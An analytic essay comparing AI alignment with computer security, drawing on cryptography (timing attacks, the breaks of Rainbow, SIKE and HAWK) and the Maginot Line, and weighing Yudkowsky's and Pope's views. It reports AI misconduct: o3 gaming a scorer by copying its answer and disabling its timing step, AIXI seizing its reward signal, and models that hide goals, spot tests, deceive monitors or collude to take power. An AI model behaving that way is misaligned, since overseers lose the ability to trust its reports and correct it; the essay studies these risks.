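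Timing attacks have worked on real systems. Yudkowsky mentions one from 2003 against web servers that used SSL, a method of encrypting web traffic. An older attack worked on Unix computers that ran a slow password calculation only when the login name existed, so an attacker could tell from a slow refusal that the name was real.

### What the proof left out

The builder's proof covered the words the program could send but not the time it took to send them. Ruling out the attack requires a stronger property. Let O(p, g) be everything an outsider can observe when the stored password is p and someone tries the guess g. For any two passwords p and q that both differ from g, the builder needs:

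O(p, g) = O(q, g)

In other words, a wrong guess must look the same from outside whatever the real password is. The program meets this condition if O includes only the words of the reply, but not if O also includes the delay. Checking all 20 letters before every reply would make the delay constant. But an outsider might also measure the chip's power consumption or the radio waves it gives off, and the builder can't prove that the list of possible measurements is complete.

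Two standard precautions would have helped even a builder who had never heard of timing attacks. One is to store a hash of the password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Changing one letter of a guess changes its whole hash, so the attacker can no longer work out the password letter by letter. The other is to limit how often anyone can guess. At one guess per second, 520 million attempts would take more than 16 years.

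An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake as the builder. Even if the developer proved that an AI can communicate only through a text window, the AI might still use that window to persuade someone to let it out. Yudkowsky thinks a superhuman AI that can talk to people would very probably be able to manipulate them.

### The security mindset

Cryptographers take such precautions because they expect to have missed something. Bruce Schneier, the author of a leading cryptography textbook, calls this way of thinking the security mindset. It means asking how a design could be made to fail, and presuming it flawed until it survives sustained attack. When Schneier first heard of SmartWater, a liquid people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

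Thinking up attacks is only part of the skill, according to MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky. A programmer with what he calls ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal the password file, so the programmer encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. The programmer could then encrypt that key with another, and so on up to seven keys. But anyone who can read the whole disk will probably get all seven, just as programs written to the same specification may share a mistake. Storing only hashes of the passwords is better because the system stays fairly safe even if someone reads the file.

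Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to an AI that might improve itself overnight. When the person he was talking to thought it unlikely that an AI would improve that fast, Yudkowsky replied that the design shouldn't depend on anyone guessing the speed correctly. The system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it. This is good advice whether or not rapid improvement is likely, but it only works if the system can measure its own improvement accurately, and developers would have to justify that assumption too.

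Yudkowsky also borrows Schneier's warning that anyone can create an algorithm that they can't break themselves. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, invented a cipher at college that he thought no government could crack. Years later he found the same cipher in textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise. People tend not to search hard for faults in their own work, so cryptographers publish their designs and hold public contests to break them.

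Yudkowsky thinks it is harder to succeed at cryptography than at bridge building, and harder to know that you have succeeded. A bridge designer has to find one design that stands up, while a cryptographer has to find one that withstands every possible attack. A design that has survived a thousand attacks may still fail against the next one.

Critics can test a precise proposal much more thoroughly than a vague one. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical design for a general AI that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal and use it to train the AI. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Because AIXI was a formula, other people could check that Hay was right and couldn't dismiss his objection by saying Hutter had meant something else.

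The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would pursue science and art. Yudkowsky objected that it could get far more reward by encrypting long strings of zeros and then revealing the key. The encrypted strings would look random at first, but with the key they would compress to almost nothing.

Novel systems are harder to secure. In Yudkowsky's sequel to the dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security expert says that a careful programmer building a simple internet service can look up how others guard against attack. The builders of something entirely new, as the first superhuman AI would be, have to invent their own precautions.

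### Enigma's reflector

Yudkowsky argues for simple designs because an extra part often makes a cipher easier to break. His example is Enigma, the cipher machine that Germany used in the Second World War. Pressing a key sent a current through three rotating wheels, which replaced the letter with another. A fixed part called the reflector then sent the current back through the wheels by a different route. This scrambled the letter further, but it also meant that the machine could never replace a letter with itself, which codebreakers exploited.

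The history supports him on this point. German operators valued the reflector because it let them decode a message with the same settings used to encode it. British codebreakers often guessed that a message contained a certain phrase, and they could rule out any position where a letter of the phrase lined up with the same letter in the coded text. With a 20-letter phrase, a wrong position passes this check with probability (25/26)²⁰ ≈ 0.46, so the check eliminates more than half of the wrong positions. Mavis Lever, a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, noticed that a long Italian message contained no L at all. She realized that the operator had pressed L over and over to send a dummy message, which gave her the entire text.

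But Yudkowsky is wrong that the turning wheels kept the code from ever repeating, since the three-wheel machine's pattern repeated after 16,900 letters. He also leaves out the plugboard, a panel of cables that swapped pairs of letters before and after they passed through the wheels. The plugboard made the German army's Enigma more complicated and much harder to break. British codebreakers could break versions without a plugboard with pencil and paper, but came to rely on large machines for versions that had one. Extra parts can therefore strengthen a cipher or weaken it. The reflector weakened Enigma by creating a regularity that codebreakers could exploit, and a designer who counted only the possible settings would have missed this weakness.

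### Search without an enemy

Enigma's operators faced people who wanted to read their messages, but Soares and Yudkowsky compare AI with codebreaking because both involve search, not because they expect an aligned AI to be an enemy.

The MIRI dialogue explains why search matters. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input then has one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of triggering the fault, so neither ordinary use nor random testing would ever reveal it. Someone who understands the program might still construct such an input in an afternoon. Yudkowsky concludes that optimization matters more than the adversary, because any process that selects strongly for some result can reach states that would never occur by accident.

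Soares quotes Stuart Russell's explanation of why these states tend to be extreme. If a score depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program that has to minimize a heating bill will turn the heating off if its score doesn't include temperature.

Bird and Layzell's circuit, which evolved into a radio, is an early physical example. Soares notes that their program might have produced the intended kind of circuit in a computer simulation, which need not include the radio signals that a real board picks up. The designers had not accounted for those signals, much as the builder of the password checker had not accounted for time.

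Breeding experiments can go wrong in the same way. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024), an online essay, cites the biologist Michael J. Wade, who repeatedly selected insect populations for having few adults. Some populations bred less, as one might expect, but in others the insects took longer to mature, or the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae. There were many ways to end up with few adults, and Wade's selection favored all of them, even though the insects weren't trying to thwart him.

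AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that it had asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a program that performed a calculation quickly. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that. The code also disabled a step that the scoring program needed to time the work accurately.

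Unlike the evolved circuit, o3 could describe what it had done wrong. When METR asked whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user wanted, o3 said it didn't. The episode is good evidence that a trained model will exploit a gap its testers overlooked, even when it can recognize what they intended, but it isn't evidence that o3 wanted to harm anyone.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks the security mindset is a poor guide to alignment. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to a podcast interview, Pope (2023) argued that most fields are not like computer security. If the security mindset were useful in many fields, he wrote, more people would have practised it, and fewer would find it so counterintuitive.

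He considers machine learning especially unlike security or rocketry. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, or join parts of different models without retraining them. Doubling a model's size and changing nothing else usually makes it work better, whereas doubling a rocket's fuel tanks might make it explode. Rearranging the steps of a cryptographic procedure usually ruins it. For instance, programmers add a random string called a salt to a password before hashing it, so a thief can't look up the hash in a ready-made table. Pope says adding the salt after hashing would make the salt nearly useless.

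These examples show that trained models tolerate many changes that would wreck a rocket or a cipher, which is evidence against the idea that any small defect in an AI is likely to be disastrous. They are weaker evidence about goals, because a model that still works after someone has swapped its layers may also keep a bad habit after the swap.

Pope's most important point is that training has no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to evade it. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time, the training process won't adapt to defeat it. Pope therefore considers such a method close to a full solution. He suggests developers could improve it by training several models and having them check one another, although that would help much less if the models failed in the same ways.

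He accepts that users attack models, for instance by writing prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. But the chatbot doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. He doesn't think an AI has to withstand every possible input to be aligned, since torture or starvation could make any good person behave badly. He thinks it matters more whether the AI tries to avoid situations that would corrupt its values, as people do.

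Pope offers child-rearing as another counterexample. He imagines a parenting book on proving that your children will have exactly the goals you intend, and says this would be a terrible way to raise them. He thinks human upbringing is a better guide to training an AI than evolution is, because people and AI models both learn from experience.

Pope also doubts Yudkowsky's instincts about what works the first time. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by setting one network against another, must have failed at first. Pope says that Ian Goodfellow, who invented them, got them working in less than a day.

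In the podcast, Yudkowsky said it would be surprising for a mistake in building your first rocket to make it fly twice as high. Pope answered that Yudkowsky is a commentator predicting that the rocket will fail, not its builder, so finding a mistake in his reasons should make people more hopeful. Pope is right about mistakes in the commentator's reasons, but Yudkowsky's remark is also reasonable if he meant mistakes in the developers' plans.

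### Where the two sides disagree

The 99 per cent argument depends on what the figure measures. If 99 out of 100 training runs produce an AI with good values, Pope is right that nothing will seek out the one that doesn't. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would still be alarming, but far lower than MIRI's estimate.

The argument fails if the figure means that 99 per cent of an AI's answers are good and somebody then selects among the answers. Suppose that 1 per cent of answers fool a grader into giving them the highest score. If developers generate 100 answers and keep the one with the best score, the chance that at least one bad answer is there to win is:

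1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With 1,000 answers it is over 99.99 per cent. Many developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so a flawed grader can have a similar effect over a whole training run. Pope would answer that reward shapes how a model thinks without necessarily making it pursue high scores for their own sake. He may be right, but a model can learn to exploit a faulty grader whether or not high scores are its goal.

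A commenter on Pope's post objected that the AI itself is an intelligence inside the system. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and the commenter agreed that the training process isn't trying to trick anyone. They still disagreed about how often training would produce an aligned AI. The commenter thought alignment was a narrow target that most combinations of data and scoring rules would miss. Pope thought researchers had already made enormous progress, because models first trained on large amounts of text are better at working out what their trainers mean from a few examples.

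The same reader pointed out that parents use something like the security mindset when they childproof a home. This is fair, though childproofing protects the child's safety and doesn't shape its values. Parents also have an advantage over AI developers, since children are born with brains that already find many of the right things rewarding.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that a powerful learner puts pressure on its trainers' false assumptions, even if it has no wish to harm them. Suppose trainers reward an AI for writing good software and penalize any security holes they find. If the AI writes a program with a hole they can't see, they will give it full marks, which teaches it to write more programs like that. This example answers Pope directly, because nobody in it has bad intentions. But a commenter noted that a system can also notice a false assumption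 and do nothing about it, or even tell people.

In a comment on the Arbital essay, an earlier critic separated two worries. Developers might optimize an AI for some goal and regret achieving it, or they might train it for one goal and get an AI that pursues another. The critic thought Yudkowsky had defended the comparison with security for the first worry but not for the second. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with the wrong goal might pretend to have the right one, and that developers who had fixed every difference they could see would still not know which ones remained. His reason for thinking the second problem likely was that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people don't consciously pursue that goal.

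Pope rejects the evolutionary example. Evolution shaped the genome, which he compares to an AI's training code, and each person then learns from their own surroundings, so people raised in the modern world are more like new models trained on new data than like one model behaving unexpectedly after training. This weakens evolution as evidence about how a trained AI will behave in new situations, but the o3 case doesn't depend on evolution.

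The Arbital critic also argued that some safety methods might make an AI a hundred times as expensive, so developers would not use them. The critic wanted to find practical methods first and apply the security mindset to them later, and guessed that this would have been sensible in the early days of cryptography too. This is a good plan if developers have time to apply that mindset before the first critical try.

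### What would count as evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that one would expect Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence for the claim in its title, but that it wasn't.

Pope had already explained that such disputes are hard to settle because people argue about whether an objection has broken an alignment proposal at all, while a successful break-in in computer security is easy to recognize. He agrees that Hibbard's plan to reward an AI for human smiles would probably fail, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky showed that it would fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. In another case, a researcher built an artificial example in which training produced a self-reinforcing pattern that exploited flaws in the training process. When someone else raised the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000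 to make it a little more realistic, the results were very different. Researchers still disagreed about what this meant for real models.

Reward hacking gives researchers something more definite to study. METR could see that o3 had copied the answer, much as a cryptographer can see that someone has recovered a key. Researchers can therefore measure how often models cheat and how that rate changes as models improve.

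Pope's view would gain support if more capable models cheated less often, including on tasks whose loopholes nobody had fixed, and if cheating stayed rare when developers selected hard for high scores. It would gain further support if models reliably avoided situations that might corrupt their values. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if closing one loophole mostly led models to find another, or if more capable models cheated more often where their graders couldn't check the work.

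A low rate of detected cheating would be hard to interpret, because models might have either stopped cheating or become better at hiding it. To tell the difference, researchers can set tasks that seem impossible to check but whose answers they already know. This works only if the model can't tell it is being tested.

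## Post-quantum cryptosystems broken before wide use

Since 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public contests in which cryptographers try to break one another's designs. Much of today's encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of similar problems, which a big enough quantum computer could solve quickly. NIST wants replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers.

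NIST asked the public for designs in December 2016. It received 82 by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022, *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*). It posted the accepted designs online for anyone to study and break. 26 reached the second round in 2019, and 15 reached the third in 2020. In July 2022 NIST chose four. It issued standards for three of them in August 2024, and Encryption Consulting (2026) lists the fourth as still in draft. When NIST later chose a fifth, HQC, it expected to finish that standard in about two years.

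NIST is running a second contest to find more signature schemes, which let a recipient check who sent a message. It had received 50 submissions by June 2023, and nine were left in May 2026. NIST has based many of its decisions on attacks by outside researchers. In December 2025, Liu was still asking people to break the candidates and find errors in their security proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*).

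### What a security proof promises

NIST encouraged designers to supply security proofs but did not require them. Such a proof starts with a model of the attacker. In the usual model for signatures, the attacker can obtain signatures on any messages they choose and succeeds by forging one on a new message. The proof then gives a reduction, a procedure for turning any successful attack into a solution to some mathematical problem, so nobody can forge a signature unless that problem can be solved.

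Let ε be an attacker's chance of forging a signature in a given time, and δ the best chance anyone has of solving the problem in about the same time. The reduction loses some efficiency, which the factor L measures:

ε ≤ L × δ

If L is 1,000 and δ is one in a trillion, a forger succeeds at most once in a billion attempts. The proof establishes only L. Researchers estimate δ from the best attack they know, because nobody can yet prove that it is small. For problems of this kind, such a proof would settle P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science.

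A scheme with a valid proof can therefore still be weak. The attacker may be able to do something the proof's model leaves out, such as timing the replies, or the problem the proof relies on may be easier than people thought. Alagic and colleagues point out that a problem can be intractable in its worst cases but easy in the cases a cryptographic scheme produces. Designers have to build in a shortcut for the key's owner, and the structure that makes the shortcut possible may also help an attacker.

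### Rainbow

Ding and Schmidt proposed the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005, and it became one of NIST's three signature finalists. In 2022, Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* showed how to recover its secret key. In the version he broke, the public key is 64 quadratic formulas in 96 unknowns. The owner signs a message by finding values for the unknowns that make the formulas give a required result. This would be extremely hard with random formulas, but the owner built these around a hidden family of inputs that make every formula equal zero.

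An attacker who finds one hidden input can soon work out the rest of the key. Beullens chose a random input x and looked for a hidden input o that satisfied

P(x + o) − P(x) − P(o) = 0

where P stands for all 64 formulas. The terms that are quadratic in o cancel, leaving 64 linear equations, which are easy to handle. They eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns, and a computer can solve what remains. Only about one x in 15 has a suitable o, and testing each x took 3 hours and 32 minutes, so an attack took 53 hours on average.

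Cryptographers had believed that breaking this version would take at least 2¹²⁸ operations. According to IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop*, a billion computers, each doing a billion operations a second since the universe began, would still not have finished. Rainbow's designers had enlarged the keys slightly for the final round, but that made the attack only 256 times slower, so it would take about 19 months on the same laptop. Much larger keys would have made Rainbow secure but less efficient than Oil and Vinegar, the simpler scheme it was based on.

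Beullens recounts that researchers actively attacked Rainbow and its predecessors in the early 2000s, and that progress seemed to level off after 2008. It resumed when Rainbow entered NIST's contest, so the lull was probably due as much to a lack of interest as to Rainbow's strength. Better attacks in the second round led the designers to enlarge the keys, and in the third round Beullens found an attack that made the smallest version about a million times easier to break. The designers argued that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements.

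Beullens exploited the hidden inputs, which random equations don't have, so solving quadratic equations in general is as hard as it was before.

### SIKE

SIKE lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a public line. It grew out of SIDH, a method David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round on 5 July 2022, and by the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had published a program that broke it. Doge Protocol (2022) quoted their running times in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a thread on NIST's mailing list. Breaking the smallest version submitted to NIST took about 62 minutes on one processor core, and breaking the largest took less than 21 hours, so using bigger keys did not make SIKE secure.

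Both people start from the same elliptic curve, a kind of curve often used in cryptography. Each takes a secret walk through a huge network of related curves and publishes the curve where the walk ends. Working out a walk from its two ends seems very hard. Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, wrote that the best earlier general attack would take about the fourth root of p steps, where p is a public prime number, or about 2¹⁰⁸ steps for the smallest version. But to combine their walks into a shared key, both people must also publish where their walks send certain agreed points. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, noted that these points "have always been a concern".

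Castryck and Decru used the points to check guesses about the secret walk. They paired the curve at its end with another curve and followed a path through a network of two-dimensional objects. A theorem that Kani published in 1997 implies that if the guess is right, the path ends at an object that splits into two separate curves. Sutherland puts the number of such objects at about p²/288, compared with p³/2880 that don't split, so a wrong guess would reach one by chance with a probability of about

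(p²/288) ÷ (p³/2880) = 10/p

which is practically zero. An attacker can therefore recover the secret a digit or two at a time, as in the timing attack on the password checker. In the smallest version the secret has 137 digits in base 3, giving about 2 × 10⁶⁵ possibilities, but by Sutherland's estimate the attacker has to try only about 300 paths.

Earlier researchers had used the published points to break versions with unbalanced parameters and to attack people who reused a key. They hadn't made the connection with Kani's theorem, which had been in print for 25 years. According to *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, a second team found a similar attack independently, although one of its members had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project.

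Jao called the result legitimate and "very impressive" on the day the thread began. He mentioned a possible repair, starting from a random curve, but warned that attacks "always get better, never worse". Eleven days later another list member pointed to a two-page paper that claimed to break the repaired version too.

SIKE's security depended on the false assumption that the secret walk was hard to find even with the extra points. Finding a walk from its two ends alone still appears to be hard.

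### HAWK

HAWK, a signature scheme from 2022, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key describes a grid using short vectors, and the public key describes the same grid in a way that hides them. HAWK was fast, and its signatures were only 555 bytes long. NIST advanced it to the third round of the second contest on 14 May 2026, while asking for more study of its security assumptions.

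On 28 July Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one of the company's researchers, had found an attack that roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, after confirming the result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped the model organize its work. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

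Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack. HAWK uses numbers built from a quantity called ζ, and its arithmetic still works if −ζ replaces ζ everywhere. If B is the secret key and τ(B) is the same key after this replacement, the attacker looks for

V = B⁻¹τ(B)

V comes from the secret key, but it satisfies equations that anyone can write down from the public key. Those equations define a new grid with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors. Short vectors are much easier to find in fewer dimensions. An attacker who finds V can use a method from 2025 to convert it into a working key.

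The table gives the estimated number of basic computing steps needed to recover a key. The last column uses the same kind of estimate HAWK's designers used to set their key sizes.

| Version | Designers' estimate | New attack, proven bound | New attack, designers' kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 2¹⁴⁷ |

At a billion billion steps a second, 2¹⁰⁸ steps would take ten million years, but 2⁸¹ would take about a month. These figures leave out the memory needed, and Anthropic still considers both versions impractical to attack. Straznickas and Weis recovered keys only for HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers had published as a challenge. The recovery took a few hours on one server.

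Reviewers had come very close to finding the attack. Fourteen months earlier, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a suitable hidden symmetry of the grid could halve HAWK's security. Their paper supplied the method for turning V into a key, but they concluded that their result did not affect HAWK because nobody knew of such a symmetry. Other attackers had relied on a different symmetry of the number system, and NIST wrote in its May report that their techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK. Van Gent later said that only one modest step had been missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said the designers had pushed for efficiency and gone "one step too far". HAWK would be safe with larger keys but, like Rainbow, no longer competitive.

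HAWK's designers had overestimated how hard the underlying problem was, though the security proof itself held. Saarinen (2026) observed in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that HAWK's proofs had become more rigorous over the years while the assumptions beneath them had become less tidy. In 2024, for example, researchers found a symmetry that broke one of the original assumptions, and the designers reworded the assumption to exclude that symmetry.

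A separate flaw did involve the model of the attacker. HAWK's specification cited an earlier analysis to claim some extra protections. Dao (2026) refuted the claim in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*. By definition, those protections must hold even against attackers who register public keys they choose themselves, but HAWK's reference program hardly checked whether a key was valid.

### How much a clean record is worth

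Cryptography still relies on trial and error as well as theory. Cryptographers have exact definitions and proofs, which alignment researchers mostly lack, but they still invite anyone to attack a design for years before they rely on it. NIST has chosen five of the 69 candidates it accepted in 2017, and much of what it learned about the rest came from watching people break them.

Even so, years without a successful attack are fairly weak evidence. Suppose a scheme has the same chance h of falling each year. The chance that it survives T years is (1 − h)ᵀ, and the largest h that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of this is

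h = 1 − 0.05^(1/T)

By this calculation, SIDH's 11-year record just before the attack was still consistent with a 24 per cent chance of a break each year, at the usual level of confidence. For Rainbow, which lasted 17 years, the figure is 16 per cent. The calculation also treats all years alike, although the chance of a break depends on how many capable people are trying and what tools they have.

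A failed attack can also give false reassurance. In June 2026 four researchers published what they thought might be a fast attack on HAWK, based on four unproven but plausible assumptions. Saarinen spent two days testing it with help from AI models. One step should have kept succeeding fairly often, but it worked in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice the size. He published his refutation on 5 July. Observers could have counted this as another attack that HAWK had survived, but Anthropic had already sent HAWK's designers its own attack in June.

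HAWK had been tested almost entirely by human attackers, and its record against them was a poor guide to what a stronger attacker would find. MIRI expects evidence to fail to carry over in this way when AI becomes more capable. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, wrote to NIST's mailing list that in the worst case AI might break every cryptosystem that people have designed.

AES, the standard cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data, has had 25 years of intense scrutiny, and so far it has withstood attacks by AI much better than HAWK did. Anthropic spent about as much on attacking it as on HAWK. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its kind on a weakened version of AES by a factor of at least 200. The weakened version has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, and the attack doesn't work on the full cipher. Even on the weakened version, the attack requires the victim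 to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which is impossible in practice.

### Messages that someone has already recorded

Rainbow and HAWK are signature schemes. If someone breaks a signature scheme, its users can stop accepting the old signatures and switch to another scheme, though some may already have accepted forgeries. A break is more dangerous for SIKE, which protects secrets. Once Castryck and Decru published their program, anyone who had recorded a conversation protected only by SIKE could have decrypted it. A software update would protect later conversations but not the one already recorded.

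In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on a small share of real web traffic. They combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve method, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both. The elliptic-curve method kept the traffic secret when SIKE was broken, but anyone who saved a copy could now read it with a quantum computer able to break that method.

Recordings also make it dangerous to wait for a perfect replacement. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reasoned that if messages must stay secret for x years and replacing the old systems will take y years, people are safe only when quantum computers are more than x + y years away. If x is 20 and y is 10, quantum computers must be more than 30 years away. Every extra year of testing adds to y. Mattsson (2026), in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, expected no final standards from the second contest until around 2030, and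 thought this too late for many long-lived devices.

Using an old and a new cryptographic method together reduces the risk of switching to the new one too early. AI developers try something similar when they have a second system monitor a model, since a disaster then requires both a misaligned model and a monitor that misses what it does. But a capable model might try to deceive its monitor, whereas the flaw in SIKE did not weaken the elliptic-curve method used with it.

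### Attacking something that stays the same

A cipher stays the same while people attack it, so their results accumulate. Van Gent and Pulles published a method that was missing one ingredient, and it still worked when Mythos Preview supplied the ingredient a year later. But AI developers keep replacing their models, and nobody can fully list how each new one differs from the last, so a year of failed attacks on the old model may reveal little about its successor.

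An AI developer could freeze a model and let outsiders attack it for as long as NIST's candidates undergo public review. HAWK had been under public review for more than three years when it was broken, and AI companies released several generations of models in that time. A company that waited that long to release a model would be offering an obsolete product, unless its competitors agreed to wait too.

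Cryptographers also learn a lot from weakened versions of a cryptosystem. HAWK-256 differs from HAWK-512 mainly in one number, and a formula predicts how the computation needed for a known attack grows with that number. Straznickas and Weis could therefore break HAWK-256 in an afternoon and estimate fairly precisely how much security the larger versions had lost. The formula doesn't cover attacks that nobody has thought of. AI developers can test small models, but they have no comparable formula for how a model's tendency to deceive people changes as it becomes more capable.

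Checking an attack can be as hard as finding one. The AES attack takes too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct, although the model had found it in a week. The HAWK attack is easier to check, because anyone can run the program and see whether the key it recovers produces valid signatures. Most claims that an AI is safe or unsafe are harder to check than either attack.

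A cipher, like the F-1 engine, can't recognize that it is being tested, whereas an AI model might. If a hundred cryptographers fail to break a cipher, the worst explanation is that it has a flaw they weren't clever enough to find.

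## The Maginot Line and the dispute over how much earlier trials teach

Cryptographers can delay using a new cipher until they trust it, even if waiting has drawbacks, but a country preparing for war can't choose when its defenses will be tested, and its enemy decides how. One such case is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929 to stop another German invasion. Yudkowsky uses it in addition to his two space probes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*.

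### How France lost in 1940

French planners designed the Maginot Line using careful lessons from the First World War. Underground railways supplied its forts, which had air conditioning and large stocks of food and ammunition. Yudkowsky thinks the French would have easily beaten the armies of that war. But the line was too expensive to extend everywhere, and the French left a gap at the Ardennes, a hilly forest in southern Belgium and Luxembourg. He writes that French commanders expected a German army to take at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 Germany sent its main force through the Ardennes, kept French bombers away from it, and defeated France in six weeks.

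He has the outline right, but the forts mostly held, and most of the large ones were still resisting when France signed an armistice on 22 June. He also says the line covered France's borders with countries that Germany might invade first, but most of the Belgian border had only light defences. The French planned to fight in Belgium and sent their best mobile troops there to meet the attack they expected. German tanks reached the river Meuse, beyond the forest, in about two and a half days, close to the lower French estimate. The bigger surprise came the next day, when German troops crossed the river without waiting for their heavy artillery, using bombers instead. They then drove to the Channel and cut off the army in Belgium.

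The French had a warning in 1938, when General Prételat ran an exercise in which German forces reached the Meuse in 60 hours. His superiors did not change their plans enough to meet such an attack.

The real history supports Yudkowsky's point better than his own version does. The First World War had taught French commanders that an attacker needs time to bring up guns before crossing a defended river. This had been true, but relying on it became dangerous. Mars Observer's managers made a similar mistake when they applied a sound lesson from Viking to a flight with different conditions.

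### Germany's single attempt

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Germany had only one attempt too, and its plan worked. Every war is a single attempt for both sides, and one of them usually wins, so having one attempt can't by itself make failure likely. The commenter, who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky about AI, thought the risk of failure came from how much the real event differs from the safe tests and how hard the task is. A general can win a war by blundering less than the enemy, but a rocket engineer has no opponent who might make a worse mistake.

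Another commenter added that a single contest helps the weaker side, because a player who wins 70 per cent of single games will win about 84 per cent of best-of-five matches. A misaligned AI that tried to seize power might also have only one attempt. The commenter's example was Agent-4, a misaligned AI in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project. Its makers catch it the first time it matters, and it can't go back and hide better.

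Germany's single attempt also came after plenty of practice. Its army had fought in Poland eight months earlier and spent the winter correcting what had gone wrong there. Its generals tested the Ardennes plan in map exercises in February. Glider troops trained for months to capture Eben-Emael, a Belgian fort that one commenter mistook for part of the Maginot Line. They took it with a new hand-carried explosive charge. Both armies had learned from earlier wars, but the Germans' experience in Poland was much closer to the fighting of 1940 than anything the French had learned from.

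France's failure was less final than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Britain survived, the Soviet Union and the United States joined the war, and in 1944 the Allies freed France using what they had learned since 1940. In MIRI's scenario, there would be no allies left to do this.

### Many battles and one war

Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that the country has only one chance. The official argues that France will fight many battles and won't fall when a single soldier does. The official adds that the Germans can't teleport into Paris and will cross the border one battalion after another, so the French can learn as the invasion proceeds.

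Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts. The founders of a shoe company can make as many trial shoes as they like, but when the money runs out they lose the company. France tried forts, army reforms and detailed plans, but together these were one attempt. The invasion was gradual, but France did not have time to watch the first battalion come out of the forest and rebuild the line before the second arrived.

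He applies the same reasoning to AI. He accepts that developers will run huge numbers of experiments on weaker systems, but argues that surviving an AI that could kill everybody depends on what people learned from AIs that couldn't. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a sensible thief would return the ten dollars. He also imagines a Greek city whose philosophers choose a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves when he knows that they are watching and that adults can punish him.

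These comparisons are stronger than the space probe analogy in one respect, because they don't depend on rapid capability gain. When the borrower receives the billion, he is no cleverer than before, and only what he can get away with has changed. An AI's opportunities could change in the same way, however slowly its abilities grew.

Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to people who expect several superintelligences to keep one another in check. He thinks the AIs would strike a bargain that left humans out. He argues that even if he is wrong about that, the scheme is still part of the single attempt, because nobody could try another scheme if it failed.

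He is right that developers can't avoid a critical try by pointing to the smaller tries inside it. But founders who have perfected their shoe are much more likely to succeed than those who haven't, and much of alignment may be like the shoe. As one commenter remarked, most of life is a single attempt in this sense, including big construction projects and many laws.

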